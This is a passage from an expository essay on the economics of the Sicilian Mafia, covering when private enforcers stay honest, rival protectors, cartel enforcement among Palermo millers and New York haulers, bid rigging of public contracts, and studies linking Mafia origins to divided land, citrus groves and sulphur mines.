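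Clients can therefore pay too little for protection to keep the guarantor honest. A guarantor with a discount factor of 0.9 will refuse a bribe of 50 only if the fees he would lose by being caught come to at least 5.6 per period when clients always find out, or 11.1 when they find out half the time. An enforcer must be paid more than someone who only sells information, because betraying the client also saves him the cost of punishing the cheat. If punishment would have cost him 20, he gains 70 from betrayal, and the minimum rises from 5.6 to 7.8. Clients will not pay more than protection is worth to them, so if the minimum is higher than that, no fee they would accept will keep the guarantor honest, and private enforcement is unworkable in Dixit's model.

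### When clients cannot leave

The calculation assumes that a client who discovers a betrayal stops paying. Dixit states that participation is voluntary in his analysis. His enforcer uses force against people who cheat his clients, but never against a client who wants to leave. A mafioso can also use force against clients who want to leave.

If clients cannot leave, the guarantor loses no income when they learn that he has cheated them. *R* and the limit are then both zero, however much he earns, however long he expects his career to last, and even if everyone knows what he did. If one client in ten can leave, a guarantor who earns 10 a period risks only 1, and the limit at a discount factor of 0.9 is 9 instead of 90.

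Gambetta, citing Franchetti, reports that Sicilians who wanted nothing to do with the Mafia could emigrate or avoid drawing attention. Both meant giving up a livelihood or the hope of a better one. A farmer who would lose 200 by abandoning his land has reason to tolerate a lot of cheating before he leaves. Gambetta adds that the people who emigrated were more often those who disliked the Mafia, so their departure reduced the opposition at home. Losing some clients therefore made the guarantor's position safer, whereas the formula treats their leaving as a punishment.

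A guarantor whose clients are trapped may still avoid ruining them, because a bankrupt farmer pays nothing next year. Dixit cites the economist Mancur Olson, who made a similar argument about bandits who rule a territory. But the guarantor has much less reason to refuse a bribe from the other side of a deal if his client can survive the loss.

Dixit's enforcer can take more from his clients than he adds to their income, even without trapping anyone by force. Before he arrived, they could still trade on bad terms, each cheating the other. Once everyone else is his client, a person who refuses to pay has nobody to trade with safely. People will then pay up to the full value of trading, including what they earned from it before he came. They could escape only by getting rid of him together, and each would prefer that somebody else took the risk.

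### Rival protectors

Clients could leave more easily if another protector were nearby, but rivals also threaten each other. In Dixit's model, large profits attract more challengers, and if the challengers shorten the guarantor's career, he has more reason to take what he can now. Private enforcement may therefore fail where it would be most valuable. Dixit suggests this may have happened in Russia in the 1990s.

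Suppose a guarantor earns 10 a year and values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. Under the honesty condition, he resists bribes up to 90 if he is safe from rivals and all his clients can leave. If all his clients can leave but rivals give him only an even chance of surviving each year, the limit falls to about 8. If he is perfectly safe but only a tenth of his clients can leave, it is 9. A guarantor with peaceful competitors could be safe and still have clients who can leave, but nothing in the Mafia's trade makes competitors peaceful.

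Rivalry also causes trouble when a buyer and seller have different protectors. Suppose a dealer under one mafioso's protection sells a lame horse to a client of another. The buyer's protector has promised to punish the dealer, and the dealer's protector has promised to keep him from harm. They cannot both keep their promises. They would lose far more in a fight than the horse is worth, so they have good reason to agree on a refund. But the one who gives way shows his other clients that his protection has limits, which may lose him more than the amount of the refund. The result may depend on which protector is stronger, so the clients cannot predict it from the merits of the complaint.

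If one family controls the whole territory, the buyer and the seller in a local sale have the same protector and this conflict doesn't arise. That is one reason for territorial monopolies. Another is that a local strongman's reputation does not spread far. The most obvious reason is that a protector without competitors can charge more. Franchetti thought that only another group just as strong and fierce could limit the expansion of such a monopoly.

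Families still need some arrangement between them to handle sales and quarrels that cross their boundaries. According to *From Wild West to the Godfather*, the Sicilian families within each province formed a coalition in the late 1950s. Each coalition settled disputes within and between families, chose a new head for any family without one, and regulated mergers, divisions and the allocation of territory. So for most of the Mafia's earlier history, families had no permanent body of this kind.

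The same work, a version of a model that first appeared in *Mafias as Enforcers* (Anderson and Bandiera 2000), explains how such a coalition could last. In the model, owners of more and less valuable property live around a circle, and thieves choose whom to rob. Enforcers set up around the circle and sell protection to nearby owners. If anyone may become an enforcer, new ones arrive until none makes a profit. If the enforcers form a coalition, it limits their number, so protection becomes more expensive, there are more thieves, and property is less safe. The coalition looks like a gang of extortionists even if it never threatens an owner, because it profits while theft increases.

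Most cartels are fragile because each member gains by secretly charging less than the agreed price. This coalition has no price agreement to break. It controls only the number of enforcers, and each member chooses his own fees and customers. The main danger comes from outsiders, so the coalition keeps the men it pushed out of the trade on a wage, as hangers-on. If a newcomer appears, it can put enough of them to work to make protection unprofitable for him, and he leaves. Members also share one another's reputation and information, so they can frighten people more easily than a newcomer could. Where newcomers can establish themselves as easily as members, the coalition is precarious, and a small advantage for the newcomers would break it.

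The model also predicts that mafias are most likely at intermediate levels of development. In very poor places, so many men turn to theft and enforcement that there are too many enforcers to organise. In rich places, would-be thieves have better jobs, so there is little demand for protection.

This explanation works better for outsiders than for rivals within the coalition. The model covers coalitions that form peacefully and share their profits, with little on a member who wants to take another's territory by force. Families can promise each other to respect boundaries, but like the clients who come to them, they need someone to enforce the promise. No stronger guarantor exists to punish a family that breaks it, so each has to rely on the others to retaliate.

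Gambetta describes the early Mafia as an uncertain coalition of local monopolies that at different times cooperated, ignored one another or fought. Competition probably eliminated the less organised groups, so later mafias should have been better organised. Yet no group subdued all the others, and the groups did not dissolve into ordinary society. Gambetta calls this a "turbulent equilibrium". Individual families rise and fall, but the people around them still have no good reason to behave differently, so mafiosi continue to find customers and recruits. He admits that nobody properly understood why stable cooperation between the groups kept failing.

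### The war of the early 1980s

In 1981 the Corleonesi, a faction from the town of Corleone led by Salvatore Riina, murdered two leading Palermo bosses, Stefano Bontate and Salvatore Inzerillo, within a few weeks of each other. They went on to kill their rivals' allies and relatives. The coalition that was supposed to settle disputes between families did not prevent this.

Tommaso Buscetta, who had ties to the losing side, confessed after half his family was murdered. Gambetta uses his confession as an example of how violence can undermine the cooperation it usually supports. Fear of violence normally keeps people silent, but too much violence can lead them to break the code for revenge.

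A penalty deters people only if they can avoid it by doing what is asked of them, which may also help explain why Buscetta talked. Some of his relatives had died before he told the magistrates anything, so his silence had not protected them. The Corleonesi could still threaten him and his remaining relatives, but he had little reason to believe that they would spare anyone if he kept quiet.

Gambetta notes that most of the people who had gone over to the police were widows of mafiosi killed by other mafiosi. That fits both explanations, since a widow may want revenge and may also have lost the person her silence protected. He gives no figures, and neither explanation rules out other motives, such as the hope that the state would protect those who talked.

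The war also gave mafiosi less reason to keep their promises to one another. A man who might be killed within months had little to gain from future fees or from a good name among his associates. The arrests that followed Buscetta's confession shortened careers further. In 1988, Gambetta wrote that it was hard to say whether the confederation of families could still operate after years of internal conflict and state repression. But he observed that a mafia had re-emerged after every earlier war, whether among the families or with the state.

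## How the Mafia enforces cartels and illegal deals

Mafiosi also sold their services to firms that wanted to stop competing with one another. A cartel is an agreement among firms to fix prices or to share out customers or contracts. Its members face much the same problem as the farmer and the miller, and courts generally refuse to enforce such agreements.

### What a firm gains by undercutting

Suppose ten mills each grind 100 loads of grain a month, at a cost of 6 a load. Competition holds the price at 7, so each mill earns 100 a month. If they all agree to charge 10 and customers bring as much grain as before, each earns 400. But one mill could lower its price to 9, take customers from the others and grind 300 loads, the most its machinery can handle. It would then earn 900, which is 500 more than it earns by keeping to the agreement.

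A penalty of 500 for each month of undercutting removes this gain if the other mills always find out. If they discover only one offence in four, the penalty has to be 2,000, or five months' earnings at the cartel price.

The mills could punish the cheat themselves by cutting their price back to 7. But that would also cost every honest mill 300 a month, so each would rather leave the punishment to the others. A violent enforcer can burn the cheat's storehouse and leave the price at 10 for everyone else.

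A cheat is also harder to detect when there are many firms. With only three mills, one that ground 300 loads would take all the customers of the other two. With ten mills, each of the others would lose about 22 of its 100 loads. With fifty, each would lose about 4 and might blame a slow month. Bandiera (2002), in *Land Reform, the Market for Protection*, gives two further reasons why punishment may work less well in large groups: the same two members meet less often, and news about a cheat is harder to spread. She adds that neither field studies nor experiments have found a clear link between group size and cooperation. The number of firms alone is therefore not enough to infer that a trade needed an enforcer.

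Gambetta studied such trades in Sicily, and the economist Peter Reuter separately studied them in the United States. *Conspiracy among the many* (Gambetta and Reuter 1996) combines their cases and concludes that the most important protection that racketeers sell to legal industries is enforcing agreements that divide business among independent firms. It rejects the views that racketeers mostly scare off honest competitors for one monopolist or mostly impose themselves on dealers who would rather do without them. In some cases, perhaps most, the owners of the firms that racketeers coerce benefit most.

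A miller in the example should accept a threat against himself if the same threat binds the other nine, because his earnings then rise from 100 to 400, less the enforcer's fee. He would still prefer to undercut the other nine while they kept to the agreement.

Firms in a cartel can fix prices, divide up customers, or take turns winning contracts. An enforcer can probably police a division of customers more easily than a price agreement, because only the buyer and seller need to know about a secret discount, while anyone in the street can see a different firm's cart at a customer's door. Under any of these arrangements, the enforcer also has to keep newcomers out, since a price of 10 for work that costs 6 will attract them.

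### The millers of Palermo in the 1870s

Franchetti described a cartel of this kind that the authorities had recently discovered around Palermo. The main purpose of the society of the *Mulini* (mills) was to keep the price of milling high, though it looked like a lawful consortium for collecting and paying the milling tax. Each new member declared his average earnings, and the society guaranteed them. It then ordered some mills to close and paid their owners their average monthly earnings. The other members funded this through a levy of just over 5 lire per *salma* (a Sicilian measure) of flour and just over 3 per *salma* of semolina. They seem to have divided any surplus in proportion to their earnings.

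The levy may also have discouraged undercutting. Suppose five of the ten mills in the example close, and each of their owners receives 400 a month. The other five mills now grind 200 loads each and pay a levy of 2 a load, which raises the necessary 2,000. A mill that keeps to the agreed price still earns 400, because it keeps 2 on each of its 200 loads. A mill that lowers its price to 9 and grinds 300 loads keeps only 1 on each and earns 300. Undercutting is therefore less profitable, as long as the mill pays the levy on everything it grinds. If it pays no levy, it earns 900 again, so the enforcer's main task is to collect the levy.

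According to Franchetti, when a member refused to pay, the society first had his animals killed or his crops burned. If he still refused, it had him killed. It treated millers who refused to join in the same way, and some quickly gave up their trade after merely being advised to join. A group of pasta makers had been negotiating with a steam mill for flour below the society's price, but they broke off the talks to avoid a conflict.

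A second society, the *Posa*, organised mill hands and carters. Its members could not compete with one another, and its head decided which of them worked. Mill owners had to employ its members and pay dues for the mill hands. The society used some of the money to support old and sick members, and sent 0.42 lire a day to those serving in the army.

Franchetti regarded this mutual aid as the society's apparent purpose, but Lanfranca (2022), in *The price of bread*, takes its history more seriously. He found that all the first mafia organisations after Italian unification had a mutual-aid side, and that some hid behind artisans' associations, which had traditionally controlled their neighbourhoods. He saw the results most clearly in wheat processing. So the millers' cartel may have grown partly out of existing trade associations, and a mafioso may have taken over a cartel that the trade had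 begun to organise itself.

Franchetti recorded the levies but not the price of milling with and without the society, so we cannot work out from his figures how much more people paid for flour.

### Trades that suit an enforcer

Reuter identified the New York trades most open to racketeers, among them dry cleaning, trucking, garment making, dock work, construction, rubbish collection and the wholesale trade in meat, fish and poultry. According to *Mafia Emergence* (Schneider, 2016), these trades all consisted of many small firms with low profits, high labour costs and much the same product. Firms often failed, and new ones could start easily. Under these conditions, a small difference in price can lead many customers to switch firms, and no firm is large enough to discipline the rest.

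In New York's rubbish-hauling industry, racketeers policed the division of customers among the firms. When Reuter described the industry in the Cato Institute's *Regulating rackets* in 1984, it had about 300 firms and 800 trucks. The largest firm had fewer than 20 trucks, under 2.5 per cent of the total, and a fifth of the firms had only one. Most of the owners were Italian, and many were related. Reuter traced these ties to small haulers' need to borrow a truck at once when one broke down, and he observed that such cooperation also made collusion easier. The three national waste companies were absent from the city, which is consistent with someone keeping newcomers out, though they may have had other reasons to stay away. The article appeared about a decade before the city's main prosecutions of its haulers, so it doesn't cover what happened to prices once the enforcers had gone.

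Gambetta interviewed flower, fish and vegetable traders, builders and radio taxi operators in Palermo. According to Schneider, he learned that mafiosi helped firms in these trades keep others out, but that greed, paranoia and sabotage easily upset full cartels.

The meat trade shows how widely such an arrangement may have to reach. In the mid-1960s, the anthropologist Peter Schneider attended five banquets in western Sicily celebrating a peace between butchers from several towns, all of them Mafia associates, and a wholesaler they had quarrelled with. The leaders of the local families arranged the meals and did the cooking. By the last banquet there were about eighty guests, including a mayor and the vet who inspected animals before slaughter, an official on whom the trade depended. The banquets don't prove that anyone fixed prices, but these mafiosi had settled a dispute that crossed town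 boundaries.

Police later accused Cosa Nostra of imposing minimum meat prices on butchers in Palermo. The New York Sun's *Sicilian Mafia Caught Fixing Meat Prices* reports that police used hidden microphones to record meetings in a shack outside the city and arrested twelve people, partly on suspicion of extortion. A minimum price can benefit the sellers who have to charge it, but it is unclear from the police account whether any of the butchers had wanted one.

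### Rigging public contracts

Franchetti had already reported that people around Palermo used violence, or the fear of it, to keep dangerous competitors away from public auctions. GI-TOC's *Once upon a time in Palermo* (2022) describes how Cosa Nostra took control of bidding for public contracts during the city's long building boom, from the 1950s to the early 1990s.

In a simple Italian tender, the public authority sets a base price and the firm that offers the largest discount wins. Suppose the base price is 10 billion lire and competition would produce a discount of 20 per cent. If the firms agree that one of them will offer 2 per cent and the rest will offer less, the authority pays 9.8 billion instead of 8 billion. The losers cooperate because they expect to win later contracts. But a firm that has already won its contract gains nothing by letting the others win, unless someone can punish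 it for bidding.

In the 1980s Angelo Siino, a builder close to the Brusca family, who were leading figures in Cosa Nostra, rigged public tenders. The Procura di Palermo's *Relazione sulle modalità di svolgimento delle indagini mafia-appalti* (2023), the prosecutors' account of their investigations from 1989 onwards, describes his method. His organisation contacted the firms that had qualified for a tender and used threats and promises of future benefits to persuade them not to bid, or to offer a discount it had chosen. Afterwards, if the authority had excluded a firm, the organisation dissuaded it from appealing.

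The largest scheme concerned SIRAP, a publicly owned company that was to build twenty industrial sites with money from the Sicilian regional government. The sites would cost about 50 billion lire each, or 1,000 billion in total (about 516 million euros at the rate Italy later used to convert the lira). The tender for one site, at Petralia Soprana, was worth about 26 billion lire. SIRAP excluded a company called Tor di Valle, and firms belonging to Siino and an associate won. Tor di Valle thought its exclusion was unlawful and planned to appeal.

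Another of Siino's associates told the company's manager in Sicily that the appeal would certainly succeed, and that this would endanger all the other contracts "we have organised". Siino then visited the manager. He said that Sicilians were hospitable to outsiders who respected the rules of the game, but that others might slip on a banana skin, as the builder Giuseppe Taibbi had done. Taibbi, whose firm had been Tor di Valle's partner on another contract, had been murdered in 1989. Siino also offered to help the manager with any future problems. The company dropped its appeal.

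Police wiretaps recorded the manager describing this visit soon afterwards, which is much better evidence than a memory given in court years later. The wiretaps are weaker evidence that the Mafia controlled public works across the whole island. The prosecutors found many of the recorded conversations ambiguous and looked for support in other cases.

Siino later became a witness for the state. Messina Antiusura's *Appalti pilotati dalla mafia* (2022) reprints a newspaper report of his testimony about the road from Palermo to Sciacca. He said he chose which firms would take part, got the sealed bids from officials, opened them and decided the winning discount. He claimed he bribed one official with a million lire, about 516 euros, and a more senior one with a second-hand car.

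Some firms approached Siino themselves. Two builders had founded a company in 1988 that could not compete for the largest contracts because it was not on the national register of builders. They took over an indebted firm to get around this, then explained their problem to Siino, according to testimony reported in Messina Antiusura (2022). Builders like these wanted to join the cartel, unlike some of the Palermo millers, who had preferred to leave their trade.

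Giovanni Brusca, who ran the scheme with Siino, testified about where the money went. The Camera dei deputati, the lower house of the Italian Parliament, published his testimony in a report by its Antimafia Commission. Siino divided the contracts among firms and collected one payment for the Mafia's local districts and another for politicians. Brusca said he and Siino passed on only part of the politicians' money. They kept some for themselves, and some went to Salvatore Riina and Brusca's father to buy arms and meet Cosa Nostra's other needs. Brusca gave no percentages in this testimony.

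Politicians were paid for their help, but they also influenced how public contracts were funded and awarded. Brusca said that the SIRAP programme got its funding through Salvo Lima, a powerful Christian Democrat and former mayor of Palermo, who also warned that rival factions would block the work unless they received bribes. Giornale di Sicilia's *Appalti. “E Lima favorì la ‘coop rossa’”* (2000) reports Siino's recollection that Lima once took a contract away from a firm the bosses favoured and gave it to a left-wing cooperative. An analysis in Messina Antiusura (2024) calls the late-1980s arrangement the "pact of the little table", in which politicians, businessmen and mafiosi divided up public contracts as equals.

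Officials who controlled entry to a trade could keep firms out with little or no violence. Between November 1959 and November 1963 Palermo issued 4,205 building licences, and the Antimafia Commission reports that 80 per cent of them went to five men. Most were labourers of modest means who acted as fronts for the real builders. Vito Ciancimino was the councillor in charge of building at the time, and in 1992 a court found that he had belonged to Cosa Nostra.

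### Deals between criminals

Criminals, who cannot sue one another, bought the same service. Schneider, citing Gambetta's 1993 book, reports that pickpockets and purse snatchers in Palermo relied on mafiosi to drive intruders off their territories and to find buyers for stolen goods. The thieves were in effect a cartel, which the mafiosi enforced. Mafiosi also returned stolen goods to their owners for a fee.

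Bribes are also illegal deals that someone may want to enforce. Progetto San Francesco (2025) reports Siino's claim that, in a case involving wholesale food markets, the boss Nitto Santapaola had the president of a consortium beaten for being too greedy over a bribe worth billions of lire. Siino said a leading politician had asked for the punishment. This is one witness's accusation. Of the three leading politicians charged in the investigation, two died before the trial and the court acquitted the third.

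Siino had no such remedy when one of his own deals failed. The Antimafia Commission reports that Siino admitted giving Lima 400 million lire in March 1991 to prevent his own arrest, but the police arrested him anyway. Lima told Siino's wife that Judge Falcone had been watching too closely. Siino could hardly tell whether Lima had tried and failed or had kept the money without trying.

Drug consignments make this difficulty worse because many people handle them. Suppose ten kilograms of heroin leave a refinery and only eight reach the buyer after passing through four couriers. The buyer knows that someone stole two kilograms but not who, and a guarantor who punishes the wrong courier will frighten the honest ones and leave the thief unharmed. In the late 1970s Sicily became a centre for refining Southeast Asian heroin and shipping it to the United States, and people along the route had many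 chances to skim or dilute the product. A Palermo family could punish a local refiner, but it had little power over a supplier in Asia. Many mafiosi had also invested in the trade, so the men who should have judged a dispute were often parties to it. Gambetta links the suspicion this trade created to the killings of the early 1980s, and calls 500 deaths a conservative estimate.

Some criminals manage without a guarantor. Washington Monthly's *How violence is a source of trust* (2013) discusses work by Paolo Campana and Federico Varese on how criminals can trust each other when each knows of a violent act the other has committed. Either can then expose the other if he cheats. Franchetti described something similar in 1876. Men who accepted commissions to murder looked into the client's social position, character and past to make sure the bond the crime created would not favour only the client.

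This may help explain why large drug organisations do not always sell enforcement. Reuter and Paoli (2020), in *How Similar Are Modern Criminal Syndicates to Traditional Mafias?*, found that trafficking groups in Colombia and Mexico only occasionally settle disputes for other criminals, although they are rich and extremely violent. So a need for enforcement and a supply of violent men are not enough to produce a guarantor.

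### Who loses, and who keeps the profit

In the invented cartel, customers pay 3 more for each of 1,000 loads, so they lose 3,000 a month whether the mills or the enforcer end up with the money. In Palermo the cost of the *Posa* also reached people outside milling. It seems to have charged grain brokers for each *salma* in their warehouses, and the brokers recovered the money from the grain's owners. Taxpayers bear the cost of a rigged public contract, and firms outside the arrangement lose the work. When Italian authorities seized 1.6 billion euros from Sicilian builders with alleged ties to the Corleone families, a police colonel said the builders had won public contracts "at the expense of honest businessmen", according to CBS News' *Italy seizes $1.76 billion from builders linked to Mafia*.

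Cartel members gain only while the enforcer's fee is less than the extra profit he secures for them. Each mill in the example earns 300 more than it would under competition, so it is still better off after paying a fee of 200. If the mills are free to dismiss the enforcer, he can charge at most 300. But if he can punish a mill for undercutting, he can also punish it for leaving. He could then charge 350, leaving the mill with 50, half of what it earned before the cartel. The owner might still keep the mill open, because he would earn nothing by closing it.

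The Palermo boss who controlled both millers' societies seems to have gone some way in this direction. He used members of the *Posa* as thugs against owners of citrus groves who refused the tenants and guards he proposed, a purpose unrelated to the price of flour. Franchetti also thought that part of the societies' income went to fixers who protected their interests in Rome. But if the society honoured its guarantee of past earnings, the millers may have lost little. The boss could have taken most of the cartel's profit and still left each miller earning roughly what he had before.

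Siino went further and took some of the contracts for his own firm. A builder waiting for his turn then had to trust an enforcer who was also a competitor. The Palermo prosecutors believed that Cosa Nostra as a whole had moved in the same direction, from demanding bribes, subcontracts and jobs to controlling the entire system of public works.

A later Antimafia Commission document, also published by the Camera dei deputati, reports that Italian courts had come to divide builders into those who colluded with the Mafia and profited, and those who submitted under duress and suffered only harm. This division supports Gambetta and Reuter's claim about the first group but not about the second, and it does not show how many builders were in each. The document also reports that more recent investigations had found Siino's centralised system no longer in use.

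The same owner can also belong to both groups. In Hong Kong, members of criminal societies called Triads slashed the tyres of minibus drivers who competed with their clients. Schneider, drawing on research by Yiu Kong Chu, reports that some of the protected drivers still joined unions, demonstrated against extortion and tried to guard the terminals themselves. They benefited when their rivals were kept out, but they apparently thought they could do this without the Triads.

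## Who bought protection in nineteenth-century Sicily

The millers around Palermo used the Mafia against one another. Landowners used it to keep thieves away from their cattle and crops, and mine operators used it to guard their ore. Economists have no figures for what the Mafia earned from any of these groups. They have tried to identify its early customers by comparing towns where it was strong with towns where it was weak, using officials' accounts of each town and information on what its people owned, grew or mined.

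### Why landowners bid against each other

Bandiera's explanation begins with the fact that there was often nobody near the cattle at night, because farm labourers lived in towns, where employers hired them by the day, and owners preferred to live in the large cities. Before Italian unification, fewer than 350 policemen usually covered the whole island, and many of them were former bandits. Owners therefore hired guards whom bandits feared. A former estate manager told the anthropologist Anton Blok that robberies stopped when he employed a mafioso, even though the man rarely came to look at the farm.

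Thieves who avoid a guarded estate can go to the next one, so an owner who hires a guard makes himself safer but puts his neighbours in more danger. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that a transaction imposes on people outside it. Bandiera compares protection to a car alarm, which makes the next car a better target and becomes less valuable once that car has an alarm too.

In her model, a fixed area of land yields total income *Y*, which *n* owners share equally. The Mafia can protect at most a share *p* of that income. Thieves take everything from an owner who has no protection. If every owner has protection, thieves still take the remaining share, 1 − *p*, and each owner is equally likely to be the victim. Each owner offers the Mafia a payment that depends on who else receives protection, and the Mafia chooses the arrangement that earns it the most.

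Suppose five owners each have an income of 20, and the Mafia can protect nine tenths of the total of 100. When all five have protection, thieves take 10, so each owner loses 2 on average. If the Mafia leaves one owner out, thieves take his whole 20 and ignore the other four, who save 2 each, or 8 together. The four would pay up to 8 to have him left out, so he must pay 8 to be let in. Every owner is in the same position, so the Mafia collects 40 in total.

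The general formula for the Mafia's revenue is

(*n* − 1)(1 − *p*)*Y*, as long as *n* < 1/(1 − *p*).

In the example, 1/(1 − *p*) is 10, so revenue stays at *pY*, or 90, with ten or more owners. With twenty owners, each has only 5, so if the Mafia leaves one out, thieves take his 5 and another 5 from the rest. More owners bid to exclude him, but each has less to gain, and the two effects cancel out.

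| Owners | Income of each | Each loses to thieves | Each pays the Mafia | Each keeps | Mafia revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 90 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 90 |

The Mafia therefore earns more when the same land has more owners, even if the numbers of thieves and cattle stay the same. It also never has to threaten anybody, because the owners drive up the price of protection themselves.

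This result depends on the owners making the offers. Bandiera writes that nothing would change if the Mafia set the prices, as long as it considered how each owner's willingness to pay depends on how many others have protection. That is hard to reconcile with her own assumptions. A Mafia that named a price and stuck to it could charge each of two owners almost 45, because an owner who refused would lose all 50. It would then collect nearly as much from two owners as from ten. Dividing the land raises the Mafia's revenue only if owners have some power to bargain, as the largest landowners probably did.

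### Whether owners would have done better without it

Bandiera also argues that each owner was right to buy protection, although owners as a class would have been better off if nobody had. The table does not show this, because if thieves take everything from an unprotected owner, all the owners would be left with nothing without the Mafia, and buying protection could not make them worse off.

The claim needs a variant that Bandiera mentions in a footnote, in which thieves rob every owner with the same probability, less than one, if nobody buys protection. Suppose they would take 40 of the 100. Five owners would then keep 12 each if none bought protection and 10 each if all did. But an owner who refused while the others bought it would lose his whole 20, because the thieves would concentrate on him. Ten owners would keep 6 each without the Mafia and nothing with it, while two owners would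 keep 30 each without it and 40 with it. Whether landowners lost as a class depends on how many there were and on how much thieves would have stolen from them without the Mafia, and nobody has measured the second.

Franchetti doubted that the landowners were trapped. In a passage Bandiera quotes, he says the upper classes had the means and the moral authority to destroy the industry of violence, but let it pursue its own interests because they wanted to use it. If he was right, the landowners could have acted together and chose not to, which differs from Bandiera's explanation.

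### Why the Mafia gains from some theft

In Bandiera's model, a protector who stopped every theft would earn nothing, because no owner would gain from excluding another from protection, so nobody would bid for it.

With five owners, the Mafia earns 40 if it protects nine tenths of their income. If it protects eight tenths, thieves take 20, which is one owner's income. Leaving out one owner now saves each of the others 4, so each owner has to pay 16 and revenue rises to 80. If it protects seven tenths, revenue falls to 70 because the owners have less left to pay with. The Mafia earns the most when *p* = (*n* − 1)/*n*, which leaves thieves the equivalent of one owner's income. That is half of all income with two owners and a tenth with ten, so the model predicts less theft where land has more owners.

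Bandiera adds that the Mafia might commission some of the thefts. Gambetta made a similar conjecture about the camorrista and the blind horse, but there is better evidence that mafiosi helped thieves. Pavlov and Sardell (2021), in *Economic Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, report from Blok's research that local bandits could not have stolen cattle without help from the local Mafia, which took a share of the proceeds. That fits the prediction, but the share alone gave a mafioso enough reason to help the bandits, even if the thefts brought him no new clients.

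The prediction also has the same weakness as the revenue formula. In this model, a Mafia that could set its own prices would earn more by protecting more income, so it would have no reason to leave any to thieves.

### Divided land and the Mafia in seventy towns

Bandiera tested the link between land and the Mafia with a parliamentary inquiry into agriculture that began in 1881. Abele Damiani compiled its volumes on Sicily. Judicial officials answered questions about the Mafia, and Bandiera coded their answers from 0 for no activity to 3 for very strong activity. Favara scored 3 because its official wrote that the Mafia ruled "as a king", and Caltabellotta scored 1 because its official wrote that the Mafia existed only to a very limited extent. The mayors reported whether most of the land in their towns was in small, medium or large holdings. Damiani's averages put small holdings below 20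 hectares and large ones above 200, but the mayors used different standards, so Bandiera combined the small and medium categories.

The sample covers 70 towns in four western provinces. The Mafia was significantly active, with a score of 2 or 3, in 3 of the 15 towns where large estates prevailed and in 28 of the other 55. None of the large-estate towns had a score of 3, compared with 11 of the others. The average score was 0.6 in the large-estate towns and 1.3 elsewhere.

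The difference, 0.71, is the coefficient in Bandiera's simplest regression. It falls to 0.70 when she allows for differences between provinces, and to 0.59 when she also includes the share of farmland under vines, a valuable crop that needed more guarding. The standard error is then 0.30, so the 95 per cent confidence interval just reaches zero. Land division alone accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation in scores, and 22 of the 55 towns with divided land had no Mafia activity.

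There are so few large-estate towns that if officials had overlooked a strong Mafia in just two of them, the share with significant activity would be a third instead of a fifth. Buonanno, Durante and colleagues point out in *Poor Institutions, Rich Mines* (2015), an article on sulphur mining, that each official was describing a whole judicial district, which could contain several towns. Bandiera appears to have treated each answer as describing one town. Such errors are more likely to obscure a real relationship than to create a false one, but they make the exact figures less reliable.

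Bandiera notes that large landowners may have been better at getting the government to provide police. If so, towns with divided land would have had worse public security, and more demand for the Mafia, even if owners never bid against each other. Her regressions also leave out citrus and sulphur. Favara, which scored 3, was a sulphur-mining town.

Pazzona tried to repeat the test on a larger sample and got the opposite result. Buonanno and colleagues report that the study used 160 observations from across the island and found the Mafia more likely where holdings were larger and land more valuable.

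The comparison of towns is also weak evidence that breaking up the feudal estates created the Mafia. Bandiera relies on the historian Denis Mack Smith's estimate that the number of large landowners rose from 2,000 to 20,000 between 1812 and 1860. But Franchetti and Sonnino thought that the class of owners had grown only a little, and Buonanno and colleagues write that the end of feudalism barely changed the distribution of land in practice. Towns with divided land in the 1880s may have had divided land long before. If so, the Mafia might still have preferred those towns, but the reforms would explain less of its rise.

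### Lemon groves

According to *Weak States* (Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca, 2020), much recent historical work places the Mafia's origins in the lemon and orange groves outside Palermo. Earlier writers had placed them on the wheat estates of the interior. Citrus trees took several years to bear fruit and needed a constant supply of water, so a grower could lose years of investment if someone damaged the trees or cut off the water.

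In *Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, Dimico, Isopi and Olsson also argue that growers in suitable places made unusually large profits because few other places could compete when foreign demand rose. Growers had to pay for trees and walls and then wait for the first crop, and the cost of starting a grove varied greatly with climate and soil. Pavlov and Sardell estimate that lemons were about 30 times as profitable as grapes or olives, although such a multiple depends heavily on whether one counts by the tree or by the hectare. With many poor men nearby and little help from the state, growers were obvious targets for thieves and likely customers for a protector.

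Dimico and colleagues used the answers lower-court judges gave in 1883 to questions about crime in their districts. Their sample covered 127 towns from the whole island, compared with Bandiera's 70 from the west. The Mafia's presence was strongly associated with citrus growing, and no other crop or industry was robustly associated with it. They also found some support for Bandiera's link between the Mafia and divided land, but the Mafia was associated with large plantations as well, which her account does not predict.

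A judge may have left the Mafia out of an answer about crime even if it was present in his district. The comparison also does not show which feature of citrus growing attracted the Mafia. Towns with lemon groves had high profits and high barriers to new growers, but they also had a crop that thieves could pick from the tree at night, and they tended to be near the coast and its ports because the climate there suited lemons. Any of these could explain the association between citrus and the Mafia.

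The earliest account Dimico and colleagues cite of how such a group worked comes from Dr Galati, who owned a lemon grove just outside Palermo. In 1872 he complained that men of honour were using more and more violence to force him to sell the grove. High profits had attracted the Mafia, as the theory predicts, but Galati was not a willing customer.

### Sulphur mines

In 1883 the authorities discovered a secret brotherhood at Favara with more than 500 members. They arrested over 200 members, and a court convicted 107, of whom 72 worked in the sulphur industry. Buonanno and colleagues asked whether Favara was typical. Sicily exported almost no sulphur at the start of the nineteenth century but nearly 500,000 tons a year by the end, when British and French industry depended on it. In 1893 the island produced 83 per cent of the world's supply.

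Working conditions in the mines gave people many reasons to fight. The operators usually paid miners once a week for the ore they had dug, and a day's ore was worth two or three times a labourer's daily wage. Each miner therefore had to guard his heap from the others until payday, with the help of boys aged ten to fifteen. Before 1893 no law dealt specifically with criminal responsibility inside the mines. The sulphur also had to reach a port safely. Mine owners, operators and perhaps the miners themselves therefore had something to protect.

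Buonanno and colleagues found that municipalities with more sulphur mines had more Mafia activity. They measured Mafia activity using the grades that Antonino Cutrera, a police official, gave 285 municipalities on a four-point scale in 1900. For sulphur, they counted the mines recorded in each municipality in 1886, including exhausted ones. Since the sulphur lay near the surface and miners had found almost all of it by then, the count is a good guide to where the ore had been. They compared municipalities only with others in the same administrative department, of which there were 24, and in a further test compared neighbours that had different amounts of sulphur.

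This design has an advantage over the studies of land and lemons, because a mafioso could influence who owned land or what they planted, but not where the sulphur deposits were. Buonanno and colleagues also found that places with sulphur had not grown faster in earlier centuries, which suggests they were not unusually prosperous before the boom.

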